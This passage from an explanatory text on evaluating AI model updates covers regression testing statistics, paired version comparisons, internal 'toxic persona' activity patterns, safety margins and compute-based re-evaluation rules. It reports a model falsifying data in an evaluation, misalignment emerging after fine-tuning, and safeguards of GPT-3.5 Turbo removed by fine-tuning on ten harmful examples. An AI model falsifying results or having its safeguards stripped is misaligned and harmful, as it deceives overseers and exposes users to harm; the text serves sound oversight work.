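Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. GPT-6 Astra falsified data at a rate of 17 in 10,000 in Apollo's test. At that rate, a regression test with 1,000 runs would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding no cases.

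### Comparing two versions directly

A developer can learn more by comparing the old and new versions question by question than by comparing their total scores. Suppose each version solves 800 of 1,000 questions, but the new one fails 60 that the old one solved and solves 60 that the old one failed. The scores are identical, although 120 results have changed. If most of the 60 new failures concern drug doses, the update may be unacceptable for a medical product.

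Testing both versions on the same questions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version solves 80 per cent of 1,000 questions and the new one solves 77 per cent. If each version had answered a separate sample of 1,000 questions, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If both answered the same questions, and the new version failed 60 that the old one solved but solved 30 that the old one failed, only those 90 changed results matter. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 400.

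A developer can also compare the internal activity of the two versions. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an activity pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that was stronger in models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning. Strengthening it in a normal model made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. The pattern could also appear before the test questions revealed any misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning.

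This is promising because it does not depend on asking exactly the right question. But the researchers already knew something was wrong with the models. It is much harder to find one worrying change among thousands of harmless ones in a routine update. An outside evaluator would also need access to the model's weights or internal activity.

### Safety margins

A developer does not have to repeat every test if the old results were far enough from the danger level. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that people get around.

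Suppose the tested checkpoint of Larch 3 scored 60 per cent on the full chemistry test, and the developer considers 80 per cent dangerous. The released version scores 61 per cent on a sample of 200 questions, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Its true score is very unlikely to be near 80, so the developer doesn't need to run the full test again. If the danger level were 65 per cent, the developer would have to, because 65 is within the margin of error.

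Deciding how wide the margin should be is harder. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A margin that covers only a little further training could therefore be too narrow for a model that is about to get new tools.

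Margins suit abilities that a developer can measure on a scale and that usually improve in moderate steps. They are less useful for behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, the widest margin that test could show, but training it on 6,000 examples raised the rate to 20 per cent.

### Rules based on the size of the change

A numerical limit would leave less to the developer's judgement. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model's results on automated tests had improved by as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

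Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

More training computation tends to produce more capable models, so a large increase is a good reason to test again. Such limits are also easy to check from a company's records. But they are a poor guide to when a developer can safely skip an evaluation. If Betley's 6,000 examples averaged 400 tokens each, they contained 2.4 million tokens, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have seen about four million times as much text beforehand.

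In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues needed even less to remove many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it on ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its refusals, but less. If the limit for re-evaluation were low enough to cover these changes, it would cover almost every update. A developer might as well run its regression suite on every update and use the size of the change only to decide when a longer evaluation is due.
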